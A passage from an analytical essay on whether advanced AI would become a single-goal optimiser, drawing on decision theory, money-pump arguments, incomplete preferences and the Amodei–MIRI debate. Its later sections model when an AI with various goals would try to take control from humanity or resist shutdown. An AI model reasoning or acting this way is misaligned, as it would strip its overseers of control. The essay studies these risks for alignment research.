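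Even that conclusion depends on how one reads the data, since people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Michel Regenwetter and two colleagues argued that a person might have transitive preferences that vary from one moment to the next. For example, someone choosing between three films might rank them A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. Each ranking is transitive, but two-thirds of the time she chooses A over B, two-thirds of the time B over C, and two-thirds of the time C over A, so her preferences seem circular on average.

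A better test adds up those three proportions. Under any single ranking, one or two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" must be true, so the total for someone who switches between rankings must be at least 1 and at most 2. The film-goer's total is exactly 2, while someone who always chose in a circle would have a total of 3 or 0. Regenwetter and others found that even Tversky's data stayed within these limits. In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober later examined a wider set of experiments designed to produce intransitive choices and found many of them consistent with transitive preferences.

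Passing the test doesn't prove that someone is transitive. A person who went round the circle one way half the time and the other way the rest would still pass, with a total of 1.5. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum criticised the method in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), which focuses on its assumption that people draw a fresh preference at random for every choice, and compares the method with another way of analysing the same kind of data. But *Risky decision making* (2016), which he co-wrote, also called the earlier evidence of systematic intransitivity "not decisive".

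The most obvious argument that humans lack a utility function is rather weak. What people want changes over time, but at any one moment their preferences between simple gambles may be fairly consistent.

### When the method of asking changes the answer

Preference reversals are harder to explain away. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets with almost the same expected value. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94.

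When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked students to choose between two bets, the students often chose the safer one, but they tended to put a higher price on the riskier one when pricing each bet separately. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott, who hoped to show that poor experimental method produced the effect, reproduced it in 1979.

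Either these people had circular preferences or their preferences depended on how someone asked. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, an overview of the research, notes that either would be a major departure from the traditional theory of rational choice. One popular explanation is that naming a price makes people think more about the size of the prize, since both are amounts of money, whereas choosing makes them think more about the chance of winning. If this is right, people partly form their preferences when asked, rather than recalling ones they already had.

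A strict optimiser wouldn't do this. But the two bets differ by only one cent in expected value, so picking the "wrong" one loses almost nothing. The experiments are good evidence that people have no precise scale of value in their heads, but much weaker evidence that they would make a similar muddle of a decision that mattered a great deal to them.

### Preferences that change as rewards get closer

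A more familiar inconsistency involves time. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued from the 1970s on that people and other animals value a delayed reward at roughly V = A / (1 + kD), where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures impatience. The curve is a hyperbola, so economists call this hyperbolic discounting.

Suppose a very impatient man has a k of 0.1 per day, and can have either £50 in 60 days or £100 in 80 days. The £50 is worth 50 / (1 + 6), or about £7, to him now. The £100 is worth 100 / (1 + 8), or about £11, so he plans to wait for it. After 60 days, the £50 is available at once and is worth the full £50 to him. The £100 is still 20 days away and is worth 100 / (1 + 2), or about £33. He takes the £50, even though he has learned nothing new and the offer hasn't changed.

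Impatience alone doesn't cause the switch. If he discounted every day of delay by the same 5%, he would value £100 in 20 days at about £36 and would take the £50. But he would have planned from the beginning to take it, because adding the same delay to both sums would shrink their values by the same proportion.

Ainslie found that some pigeons would peck a key to remove a temptation in advance. In 1995 Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein found that nearly all of their human subjects switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as both drew near. But in 2015 Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger reported that people showed little of this effect when dividing up payments of money, and considerably more when scheduling tedious work.

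Ainslie pictured a person as something like a series of selves who bargain with each other, which seems very different from a machine pursuing one objective for a thousand years. But people also take precautions against their future selves. When Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked away their savings, 28% accepted. On a small scale, these customers were protecting a present goal from a later self that might not share it, as Omohundro expects his robot to do.

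### Stopping at good enough

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people can't survey every option and calculate every result, as the standard picture of choice assumed. Instead, they decide what is good enough and take the first option that meets it, which he called "satisficing". For example, someone selling a house decides on an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. If no such offer arrives, she lowers the price.

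Satisficing and optimising can produce the same behaviour, even though they seem like opposites. Suppose a woman looking for a flat scores each one out of 100, every score is equally likely, and the time and trouble of each viewing is equivalent to losing 2 points. If the best flat so far scores r, one more viewing improves on it by (100 − r)² / 200 points on average. This gain equals the 2-point loss when r is 80. Her best policy is therefore to take the first flat that scores 80 or more, just as a satisficer with a standard of 80 would.

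Now suppose that each viewing takes off only 0.02 points, a hundredth as much as before. The same calculation gives a standard of 98. If human satisficing is mostly a sensible response to the time and effort that searching takes, a machine that could search quickly and easily would hold out for something much closer to the best. If people stop because they are content, making the search easier might change very little. Simon's observation doesn't show which explanation is right, and probably each is right for some decisions.

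### Consistency in a large sample

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), by Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman, reports one of the largest tests of whether ordinary people choose consistently. In each of 25 decisions, 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel divided a budget between two accounts, each with a 50% chance of being the one that paid out. The exchange rate between the accounts varied from one decision to the next.

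Sometimes a participant's decisions contradicted each other. Someone might choose one combination when another was available for less, and then do the reverse at different prices. Choi and colleagues measured how much a person's budgets would have to shrink to remove all such contradictions. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. The average score was 0.88, equivalent to shrinking the budgets by about 12%.

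People with more education and higher incomes tended to score higher. A score one standard deviation higher went with 15% to 19% more household wealth, even after Choi and colleagues allowed for income, education and several other differences. They suggest that better decision-making may lead to more wealth, though the survey doesn't prove this, because a third trait, such as diligence, could produce both.

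This gives some support to the view that intelligence brings optimisation, since consistency seems to go with doing well. In an informal survey by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, however, respondents judged cleverer creatures and institutions to be less coherent. The study and the survey used different standards. The Dutch participants had to be consistent about dividing small sums between two accounts, whereas someone judging a friend's coherence may be thinking of the friend's career, marriage and attempts to give up smoking.

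Experiments on choice mostly test whether a person's decisions fit some ranking, and people do fairly well, but the experiments do not test whether that ranking has a single far-reaching aim at the top. A woman who consistently preferred an evening with her children to any amount of influence would pass every test in the Dutch study and be no danger to anyone. The sceptics' premise is therefore stronger as a claim that human goals are plural and modest than as a claim that human choices are chaotic.

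### Values that may not fit on one scale

Some philosophers think that plural motivation can be a correct response to what is valuable. Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that liberty, equality, justice and other great goods are ends in themselves, that they sometimes conflict, and that they can't be measured on a common scale. Someone who gives up a little liberty for more equality has lost something real, even if the choice was right. On this view, being torn between the two isn't a failure to find one's utility function, because there may not be one.

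Ruth Chang has tried to describe such cases more precisely. Many people want to say that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other. Yet the two don't seem exactly equal either, because then a slightly more creative Mozart would have to be more creative than Michelangelo, and that doesn't seem right.

Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared in creativity. A hopeless sculptor is clearly less creative than Mozart, and one could improve that sculptor by tiny steps until he became as good as Michelangelo. It would be strange if one of these steps made comparison with Mozart impossible. She concludes that the two are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

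Many philosophers reject this and say that "more creative" is merely vague, or that we don't know the answer. If Chang is right, though, a clear-headed agent could have incomplete preferences, and more intelligence wouldn't complete them. Incomplete preferences of this kind differ from the gamblers' reversals, which most people would want to correct once someone pointed them out.

People could build a machine that doesn't respect such values. A program that maximises one number would trade liberty for equality at whatever rate that number implied, even if Berlin was right that there is no correct rate.

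### Whether the limits are only human

The main reply to the sceptics is that people fall short of optimising because they are slow, forgetful, easily tired and short-lived. A machine could be free of these limits, so it might behave much more like an optimiser. On this view, human inconsistency is a poor guide to how advanced AI will behave, just as watching people do long multiplication is a poor guide to how well a calculator will multiply.

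The reply is persuasive about satisficing, as the flat-hunter's standard of 98 suggests, and about arithmetic slips in the Dutch study. It is less persuasive about hyperbolic discounting, because the man who takes the £50 can do the sums but wants the money more when it is available soon. It barely applies to plural values. A father who loves both his children would be unlikely to choose between them even with a thousand extra years to think about it, so a lack of computing power doesn't explain why he loves both.

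In his debate with Pinker, Aaronson imagines a computer simulation of Albert Einstein that thinks a thousand times faster than the original, then adds sped-up versions of other geniuses, with thousands of copies able to work together. He thinks they would quickly become the leading intellectual force on Earth, leaving ordinary people little to do except understand their results and put them into practice. Aaronson grants that they "still don't optimize arbitrary goals". They would have the same mixed motives as the people they were copied from.

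Pinker replies that speeding up a brilliant mind doesn't make it more brilliant. He says Einstein's views on world government would have been no wiser if he had reached them in seconds, and experiments would still take just as long. Aaronson answers that his simulation already has Einstein's talent for finding good theories, and the extra speed adds to that talent. Pinker seems right that science wouldn't go a thousand times faster, but Aaronson's argument doesn't depend on that. His example suggests that minds with thoroughly human motives could far surpass everyone else. If so, the fact that a mind doesn't optimise for a goal would protect us less than the sceptics hope.

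Pinker's own view of AI creates a further problem for this argument. He calls human intelligence "a dubious benchmark for artificial systems" and asks why anyone would want to copy it when an engineer could build the best possible translator or dishwasher-emptier instead. That may be sensible advice, but the less a machine resembles a human, the less we can infer about its goals from our own mixture of motives.

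### How far one species can be a guide

Even if humans show that high intelligence doesn't require a single overriding goal, we can't infer from them how common minds like ours are among possible minds. For this purpose, the world's population of about eight billion is closer to one observation than to eight billion, because people share one evolutionary history, one kind of brain and much the same kind of childhood.

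The range of ability among people is also narrow compared with the gap between people and the kind of AI some fear. Studies like the Dutch one can show whether people who make better decisions are more consistent than others. Extending that trend, whichever way it ran, to something far more capable than any human would be a guess.

It is also unclear how much of our good behaviour comes from having many motives. Grace remarks that particularly evil people mostly do nothing too objectionable because it isn't in their interests, and she expects such incentives to constrain more capable creatures less. Someone who tries to seize a country faces police, rivals and neighbours who are about as clever as he is. For the people who have succeeded, power was one of several things they wanted, and many had families, hobbies and interests such as architecture.

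## Does competence force an agent to become an optimiser?

Omohundro argues that capable systems would turn themselves into optimisers. If he is right, we can learn little about advanced AI from the muddle of human motives, because a much more capable mind would have got rid of that muddle as it developed. Engineers would also be unable to build a capable mind that didn't become an optimiser.

The usual conclusion of this argument is that a sufficiently capable agent will behave as if it were maximising expected utility. The reasoning is that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes throw away things it values, and that a capable agent won't.

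### How circular preferences lose money

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay £1 to swap any of these for one it prefers. It starts with A. It pays a trader £1 to swap A for C, another £1 to swap C for B, and another £1 to swap B for A. It now has A again and is £3 poorer, and the trader can start another round. Philosophers call this a money pump.

Nobody lied to the agent, and it wanted every trade. This seems a good reason to expect a capable agent with something to lose to avoid circular preferences, at least once it notices them.

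A similar argument applies to beliefs. Imagine someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance that it will stay dry. She would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost her £1.20 and pay £1 whatever the weather. An agent can avoid such losses by keeping its beliefs consistent with the laws of probability, but those laws don't limit what it wants.

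### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences can be described by a utility function. Their theorem concerns lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes may depend on chance. An agent's choices fit the maximising of expected utility if, and only if, its preferences meet four conditions:

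- **Completeness.** The agent leaves no two lotteries unranked.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** Mixing the same third possibility into two lotteries doesn't change which it prefers. If you prefer tea to coffee, you also prefer a half chance of tea to a half chance of coffee, when you get water otherwise.
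- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it would give up a certain Y for a gamble between X and Z if the chance of Z were small enough, and would keep Y if that chance were large enough.

The theorem doesn't show that an agent has to meet these conditions, or that it will lose anything if it doesn't. The proof doesn't involve trades or losses. The theorem also places almost no restrictions on the agent's goals.

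Using the theorem to predict how machines will behave requires showing that breaking each condition leads to losses, and that capable machines will avoid those losses. This is easiest to show for circular preferences and harder for continuity. A machine that regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of it, and also to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. These payments may seem foolish, but each one buys a reduction in risk that the machine wants, so it never suffers a certain loss.

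Other theorems that people cite in this debate also don't show that competence forces an agent to become an optimiser. The complete class theorem, for example, connects maximising expected utility with avoiding policies that are worse than an alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Tarsney bases his account of power-seeking on agents that maximise expected utility, and calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption". He doubts that optimisation would produce such agents by eliminating the others, and cites critiques by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales.

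### Why fitting a utility function may predict nothing

Even if every capable machine fit some utility function, we might learn nothing from that about what it would do. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) shows that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Given a list of what the machine does in every possible situation, we can define a utility function that awards 1 point whenever the machine does what is on the list and 0 otherwise. The machine always gets the highest possible score, so it counts as a perfect maximiser whatever it does.

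This works for a robot that does nothing but twitch, and for an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A". Neither seems to have a goal, so it is hard to say what exploiting the twitching robot would mean.

The same trick removes the circularity from the preferences of the money pump's victim. We can say that the agent valued having C at one o'clock, B at two and A at three, and that £3 was a fair price for the variety.

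Shah accepts that a superintelligent machine would look coherent to us, because it could notice any failure that we could. But he argues that a machine with no goals could also look coherent, so we can't infer that a machine has goals just from knowing that it is intelligent. He agrees that nobody would build a brilliant machine that only twitches, but attributes this to what people want from machines. He also expects that a machine explicitly given a utility function would usually be goal-directed, because the function would have to be fairly simple.

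Restricting what the utility function may refer to would answer Shah's objection only by assuming much of what the argument was supposed to establish. If an agent cares only about how much money and material it has at the end of the day, going round in circles at £1 a swap is a mistake, but we have then assumed that the agent cares about lasting results in the world. Shah's objection therefore seems decisive against any attempt to derive goals from the theorem alone.

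Shah's objection is less decisive against a claim about probabilities. Grace (2021) argues in reply that pressure to be coherent can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. A machine that starts with conflicting goals could in principle respond to this pressure by doing nothing but twitch, but that seems an unlikely way to resolve the conflict. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts) suggests that an agent that becomes more coherent will tend to resemble its earlier self, with fewer conflicts. For example, a creature that swaps red balls for blue ones at inconsistent rates would probably settle on a single rate, and would be much less likely to start valuing one elaborate sequence of swaps.

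This seems right, and it makes what the agent wants at the start important. Pressure towards consistency might turn a vague wish for resources into a definite one, but it would also make a machine that mostly wanted to follow instructions follow them more consistently.

### Whether a capable machine would bother to be consistent

The other half of the argument is that capable machines will avoid money pumps. Developers work hard to make AI systems competent and drop the ones that do badly, so we might expect exploitable habits to disappear.

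Company boards give us reason to doubt that competence forces an agent to become an optimiser. They operate under strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no member has them. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y (Alice and Bob's votes), Y to Z (Bob and Carol's) and Z to X (Alice and Carol's). An outsider could in theory keep this board switching from one plan to the next, but companies still vote, presumably because this rarely happens or because voting has other advantages.

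To run a money pump, someone must know the victim's preferences, want to exploit the victim and have the right things to trade. People who cheat others usually find it easier to lie, make threats or take advantage of knowing more about the stock market. A perfectly consistent agent is just as vulnerable to these methods. A developer with limited time might therefore protect an AI system better by teaching it to recognise fraud than by removing its last circular preferences.

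Consistency also takes a lot of computation. A machine that described the world with only thirty yes-or-no facts would have more than a billion possible states to rank. It could use fewer facts, but would miss distinctions that might matter. Consistency may even be harder for more capable minds, since they notice more differences between options and so have more preferences to reconcile.

A machine that could rewrite itself might not want to remove its inconsistencies. Suppose the agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A designs a successor that prefers A to C but is otherwise the same. The successor would pay to swap C for A. The original agent prefers C, so it would regard this as spending money to make things worse. It might still decide that the repair was worthwhile, even though the repair would lead to some outcomes that are worse by its current preferences.

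The pressure to be consistent is probably real but uneven. It should be strongest in situations that a system meets often and where mistakes have serious consequences. An AI system that trades shares all day may become very consistent about money while remaining inconsistent about things that nobody can profit from. Many human institutions seem to be like this too.

### An agent that cannot rank all its options

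The argument depends most on completeness. An agent can pick one of two options without preferring it or thinking the two equally good, so the fact that it always chooses when it has to does not show that its preferences are complete.

Suppose a woman can't rank a job as a vet (A) against a job as a violinist (B). She prefers the vet's job with an extra £500 a year (A+) to A. But as with Mozart and Michelangelo, a small improvement doesn't settle the comparison, so she can't rank A+ against B either.

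She has an offer of A+, and an agency invites her to swap it for B. She has no preference between them, so she might agree. The agency then invites her to swap B for A, and she might agree to that too. If she accepts both swaps, she ends up with A instead of A+ and is £500 a year worse off, although she knew from the beginning which swaps were coming.

The agent with circular preferences wanted every trade, but this woman could have refused either of hers without going against any preference. So she can protect herself by never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. When the agency offers her A, she remembers that she gave up A+, which is better than A, and stays with B.

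The rule will never force her to act against her preferences if she knows what is coming, can plan ahead and has no circular preferences. Suppose that giving up A+ would leave her with a choice between A and a third job, C, which is worse than A. The rule would forbid A, so she would have to take C even though she prefers A. But both jobs are worse than A+, so she would have kept A+ if she had planned ahead.

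The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who has written a book of money-pump arguments, doesn't accept this escape. He argues that once A+ has gone, the woman has no reason to refuse A, because it is no worse than anything she can still have. He thinks it shouldn't matter to her that she could once have had something better. He defends a more general principle that a choice should depend only on what lies ahead.

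Many people would find this principle attractive, since we often advise each other not to dwell on past choices. But Gustafsson asks what a rational agent has reason to do, while the forecast is about how machines will behave. If following the rule makes a machine no worse off by its own standards and protects it from certain losses, it is hard to see why greater competence would make it stop.

The rule does change how the agent behaves. After giving up A+, the woman will refuse to swap B for A, just as she would if she preferred B. An agent with a long history of such choices might increasingly seem to have a complete ranking. But that ranking would depend partly on the order of the offers, and the agent might still have no preference between new options.

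Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off. If a machine has no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time, even when either option is made slightly better, it has no reason to spend resources to keep itself running. The proposal would be much less useful if capable machines tended to develop the missing preferences.

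### Whether something would fill the gaps

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that this would happen. Wentworth had earlier argued that incomplete preferences were harmless, but changed his mind. They imagine sharing a pizza. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least. In between, John likes pepperoni most, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy most, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They swap their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one.

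As a pair, John and David have incomplete preferences. They both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but disagree about how either compares with anchovy. If they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. So they can miss a chance to trade mushroom for pepperoni by way of anchovy.

They could both do better by signing a contract in advance. John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Together they now have a complete ranking, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. So that neither loses on average, they can decide at random whether to drop each veto, with the odds set so that they get anchovy as often as before.

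Suppose they used to end up with mushroom on 40 evenings in 100, anchovy on 30 and pepperoni on 30. With suitable odds, the contract might change this to mushroom on 30, anchovy on 30 and pepperoni on 40. They would then get pepperoni instead of mushroom on ten evenings, and they both prefer pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps like this in its preferences has a reason to commit itself to more complete ones.

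The argument shows that a pair who use vetoes can gain from a contract, but it is less clear that the argument applies to a single agent. An agent that couldn't rank anchovy against mushroom or pepperoni, but could see both offers coming, could accept anchovy and then pepperoni. This would violate none of its preferences and require no contract. If the second offer never came, the agent would be left with anchovy, which it doesn't rank below mushroom.

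Wentworth and Lorell also note that the pair in their example, strangely, ignore the future when they trade but think carefully about it when they sign the contract. They suggest that this could happen if a designer, evolution or the training process set the preferences in advance. A human designer, however, might want to keep the gaps, as Thornley does. Training is more worrying, because developers often score a system's results with a single number, and any two numbers can be ranked. The system's preferences might come to reflect some of that ranking, although a system won't necessarily value whatever its trainers used to score it.

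Part of the disagreement is about how much to expect from a competent system. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the character N argues that optimising systems will not pass up guaranteed gains. His opponent, J, thinks that many real systems meet only the weaker standard that nobody can pump money out of them. Most economists believe that no single utility function describes a real market. Wentworth and Lorell use N's view to challenge them, arguing that if the economists are right, someone could profit by arranging the missing contracts.

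That profit should attract plenty of people, so if markets still have gaps after centuries of trade, filling them must often cost more than it is worth. A machine that could negotiate and draft contracts very cheaply might fill many more. Competition and self-modification could therefore push AI systems towards completeness without ever making them fully complete.

### The argument from long tasks

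A simpler reason to expect capable machines to pursue goals doesn't depend on any theorem. Persistence helps with long tasks largely because they go wrong in ways nobody can list in advance, so a system has to be able to get back on course.

The advantage of holding to an aim grows with the length of the task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and each step has a 1% chance of sending the system off course. A system that never recovers will finish about 37% of the time, while one that notices and corrects nine in ten of these errors will finish about 90% of the time. For a task with 1,000 steps, those rates fall to about 0.004% and 37%.

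Grace's house-tidying robot gets by without this ability because someone has given it a reflex for every situation it meets. That approach is hopeless for a task such as building a hospital, where the supplier may go bankrupt or the ground may be full of old pipes. A system that starts from the intended result and works backwards to its next step is far easier to build. A commenter on the forum post *Against Instrumental Convergence* calls this "backchaining" and suggests that it may be all an agent needs to see that power is useful. The agent doesn't need a neat utility function, because it only has to imagine possible futures and move towards some of them.

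The post itself takes the opposite view, that most of the possible programs that could run a paperclip factory well enough to pass a test would do no more than the test required. One might shut down when it had nothing left to do, or write bad Harry Potter fan fiction. Other commenters reply that developers don't pick programs at random. They use methods that favour systems that achieve things, so even if most possible programs are harmless, the ones people build may not be.

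The author's example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games such as Go by playing against itself, is more persuasive. If a random change during training had made it try to get more computers, the change wouldn't have helped it win, because no move on the board could get it a computer. Training would probably have removed the change. *Against Instrumental Convergence* similarly argues that a system is unlikely to learn to resist being switched off if this never came up in training.

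This reassurance weakens as training tasks become more like real work. The obstacles in a board game are all on the board, but a system that manages a software project may face a shortage of computing power, a locked account or a person who wants to stop the work. Training on such projects could reward the system for getting round these obstacles, unless its developers took care to penalise that. The argument from long tasks therefore seems much stronger than the argument from money pumps, though less precise. It is also easier to check, because people can measure how AI systems behave as tasks get longer.

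### One lasting goal, or a new one for each task

A system that builds an online shop needs that goal only until the shop is finished. Similarly, a builder may spend two years determined to finish a bridge and the next two determined to finish a school, without a master plan that both serve.

*Contra "Strong Coherence"*, another forum post, argues against assuming that intelligent systems will have fixed final goals. It extends shard theory to other processes that produce capable systems, so we should expect training to produce a collection of habits of thought that worked. A commenter on the post disagrees, citing AlphaZero as a system that doesn't get distracted. In his view, a machine that compared long-term plans and chose the best one for some goal makes perfect sense in theory, and would try to take over the world. He thinks the open question is whether anyone will build one.

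AlphaZero can support either side of this question. It plays to win throughout a game, but it doesn't deliberately lose one game to improve its chances in later ones.

A system trained on thousands of different tasks might learn to adopt whatever aim someone gives it. Or it might acquire one lasting goal that helps with all of the tasks, such as getting good ratings from its users, even if nobody intended it to. Both systems would do well in training, so we couldn't tell from their competence which one we had.

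Two builders with different goals would build equally good bridges for an owner who never changed her mind, so we would learn more about their goals by changing the instructions halfway through. Suppose the bridge is half finished when the owner decides she wants a ferry instead. A builder whose only goal was the completed bridge would try to talk her out of it, or keep building against her wishes. One who had taken on the bridge as a job would stop work and ask about the ferry.

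## Does it matter whether an agent has one goal or many?

A builder hired to build a bridge usually wants other things too, such as good wages, the respect of other builders and evenings at home. Sceptics find such a mixture of goals reassuring. In early 2026 a public argument began over whether having one would make any difference in an AI.

### The argument between Amodei and MIRI

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that the pessimistic case makes a hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it "in a clean, consequentialist manner". He thinks experience with real models contradicts this. They first learn from a vast amount of human writing and pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", along the way. Amodei believes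 later training mostly selects among these personas and does less to give the model a new goal. It can also teach the model how to go about a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, answered with a statement by Yudkowsky. He says the only reason people describe a superintelligence as wanting one thing is that this is easier to explain. They can talk about the expected number of paperclips instead of a score that gives 2 points for each paperclip, 3 for each staple, 1,000 for each giant mechanical clock, and so on for a hundred other things. Yudkowsky expects exactly the same results from a machine that wants a hundred things, and says the number of things it wants "bears zero relevance to anything".

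In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Amodei of "a clear strawmanning of the position of the worried". He also quotes another critic, Harlan Stewart, who complains that Amodei never specifies whose view he is describing. The charge of strawmanning seems fair on the single goal, since Yudkowsky and Soares had already imagined a superintelligence that cares about ten million things.

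It seems less fair about the "consequentialist manner". Yudkowsky's machine adds up points for paperclips, staples and clocks, so it judges its actions by their outcomes, as Amodei says. But people who expect a takeover have defended this assumption openly and at length, using money-pump arguments and the demands of long tasks.

Amodei still thinks there is a real danger, and his argument doesn't depend on the number of goals either. Training produces many strange behaviours, some coherent and persistent, some destructive, and a very capable system might develop one that is all three. For example, a model might imitate science-fiction stories in which AIs rebel, decide that humans deserve extermination for what they do to animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. It might also seek power because it has acquired a power-hungry personality,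 without working out that power is useful. Amodei rejects the idea that disaster is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". Mowshowitz replies that the remaining claim, that building such systems isn't safe, is extremely modest and obvious.

### What changes when an AI has another goal

A small example helps test Yudkowsky's claim. Suppose an AI has three goals: growing tulips, proving theorems and building bell towers. The value it gets from each goal is the square root of the resources spent on that goal, so four times the resources bring only twice the value. The AI owns 3 units of resources and spends 1 on each goal, for a total value of √1 + √1 + √1 = 3. If it took control from humanity, it would have 300 units, and spending 100 on each goal would give it a total value of 30.

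Suppose also that it gets nothing if it tries to take control and fails. If the chance of success is p, trying is worth 30p on average. Leaving things as they are is worth 3, so trying is the better choice when p is greater than 0.1.

If the AI wants only tulips, without the theorems and the bell towers, it gets √3, or about 1.7, from its own resources and √300, or about 17, from everyone's. The gain is again tenfold, so an attempt is still worthwhile when p is greater than 0.1. The answer would be the same for a million goals of this kind, so Yudkowsky is right that having more goals wouldn't make this AI any less dangerous.

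The result changes if the AI also places a value W on leaving humans in charge, and loses W in any attempt to take control, successful or not. Leaving things as they are is now worth 3 + W, so an attempt is worthwhile only if p is greater than (3 + W) / 30. If W is 12, the AI needs a better than even chance of success. If W is 27 or more, an attempt isn't worthwhile even if success is certain. Concern for other people and the law keeps Thorstad from robbing a bank in roughly the same way.

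Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that an agent may have many final goals, including respect for what people want, and that something that helps with one goal may not help with the set as a whole. If staying switched on would help an AI to grow tulips, we still need to know what else it values, and by how much, before concluding that staying on would serve its goals overall. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe for humanity would greatly hinder many possible final goals, so an AI with such goals would have a reason to avoid one.

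W raises the threshold because it is a concern for human control. A fourth goal of composing symphonies would have left the threshold at 0.1. But a large enough gain can outweigh a fixed W. Suppose success would bring 30,000 units instead of 300. Success would then be worth 300 under the three original goals, and an AI with a W of 27 would try to take control whenever its chance was better than (3 + 27) / 300, which is 0.1 again. A concern for people that is strong enough to restrain one AI might not restrain another that could take far more.

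Having many goals may still be a good sign, because AI systems learn their goals from people. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticises the view of an intelligent agent as a "unitary optimizer", and points out that AI systems learn from texts that express a great diversity of human perspectives, goals and values. A system that has picked up many motives from people has probably picked up some concern for people too. This is a reason to expect W to be above zero, but a much weaker reason to expect it to be large enough.

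### Goals that can be satisfied

Suppose W is zero again, but each of the three goals can yield at most 1.2, perhaps because there are only so many varieties of tulip to grow. The AI still gets 3 from its own resources. Controlling everything would now bring it only 3.6, so an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than 3 / 3.6, or about 0.83.

It would take little to remove this AI's reason to take control. Each goal reaches its limit at 1.44 units, so giving the AI another 1.32 units would be enough. The limits also reduce how much concern for people the AI needs. With them, a W of 0.6 is enough to rule out every attempt to take control, compared with 27 without them.

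A single goal without a limit undoes most of this. If there are limits on tulips and theorems but not on bell towers, an AI with 300 units would spend about 3 on the first two goals and the other 297 on bell towers, so once it had control we would see little else, even though it has three goals. Its total would be about 19.6, and the threshold would fall to 0.15. This is why it matters that, as Yudkowsky mentions in passing, the terms in a machine's utility function would level off at different rates.

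Having more goals could make an AI more dangerous, because any of them might be a goal that nothing ever satisfies. If each goal has an independent 10% chance of being like this, an AI with twenty goals has an 88% chance of having at least one. More goals also make it more likely that at least one would protect people, but that goal would have to be strong enough to outweigh the others. Nobody knows the real odds for either kind of goal.

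Even an AI that has achieved all its goals might act to avoid losing what it has, like Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. Suppose the AI has reached all three limits but thinks there is a 1% chance that it will lose everything. If taking control would remove this risk, the AI would do better to try whenever it was more than 99% likely to succeed. That condition is demanding, but a machine with no serious rivals might meet it.

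### Rules that an agent does not weigh

So far the AI has been willing to give up anything, including human control, for a large enough gain in something else. An agent that follows a strict rule first rejects the actions the rule forbids and then chooses the best of the others. If the rule forbids taking control, the AI never compares 3 with 30, so it makes no difference whether success would bring 300 units or 30,000.

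Some formal arguments exclude agents like this by assumption. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Thornley about an agent that can interfere with its own off switch. If six conditions hold, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses the switch will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One condition is that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it has interfered with the switch. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an agent that objects to the interference itself.

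Thorstad also distinguishes between what an agent prefers in general and what it prefers in particular conditions. When his dog picks up something foul on a walk, Thorstad asks him to drop it, and the dog does. The dog would generally rather eat it, but he prefers to drop it once asked. An AI might similarly prefer finishing a job to leaving it unfinished, but prefer to stop if someone asks it to.

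Amodei's point about methods applies here too. A system that has learned to write good code isn't necessarily trying to maximise the probability that good code exists. It might understand that ruling the world would help it finish a program, and still just write the program. Most human programmers behave this way, although that may be partly because they have little chance of ruling the world.

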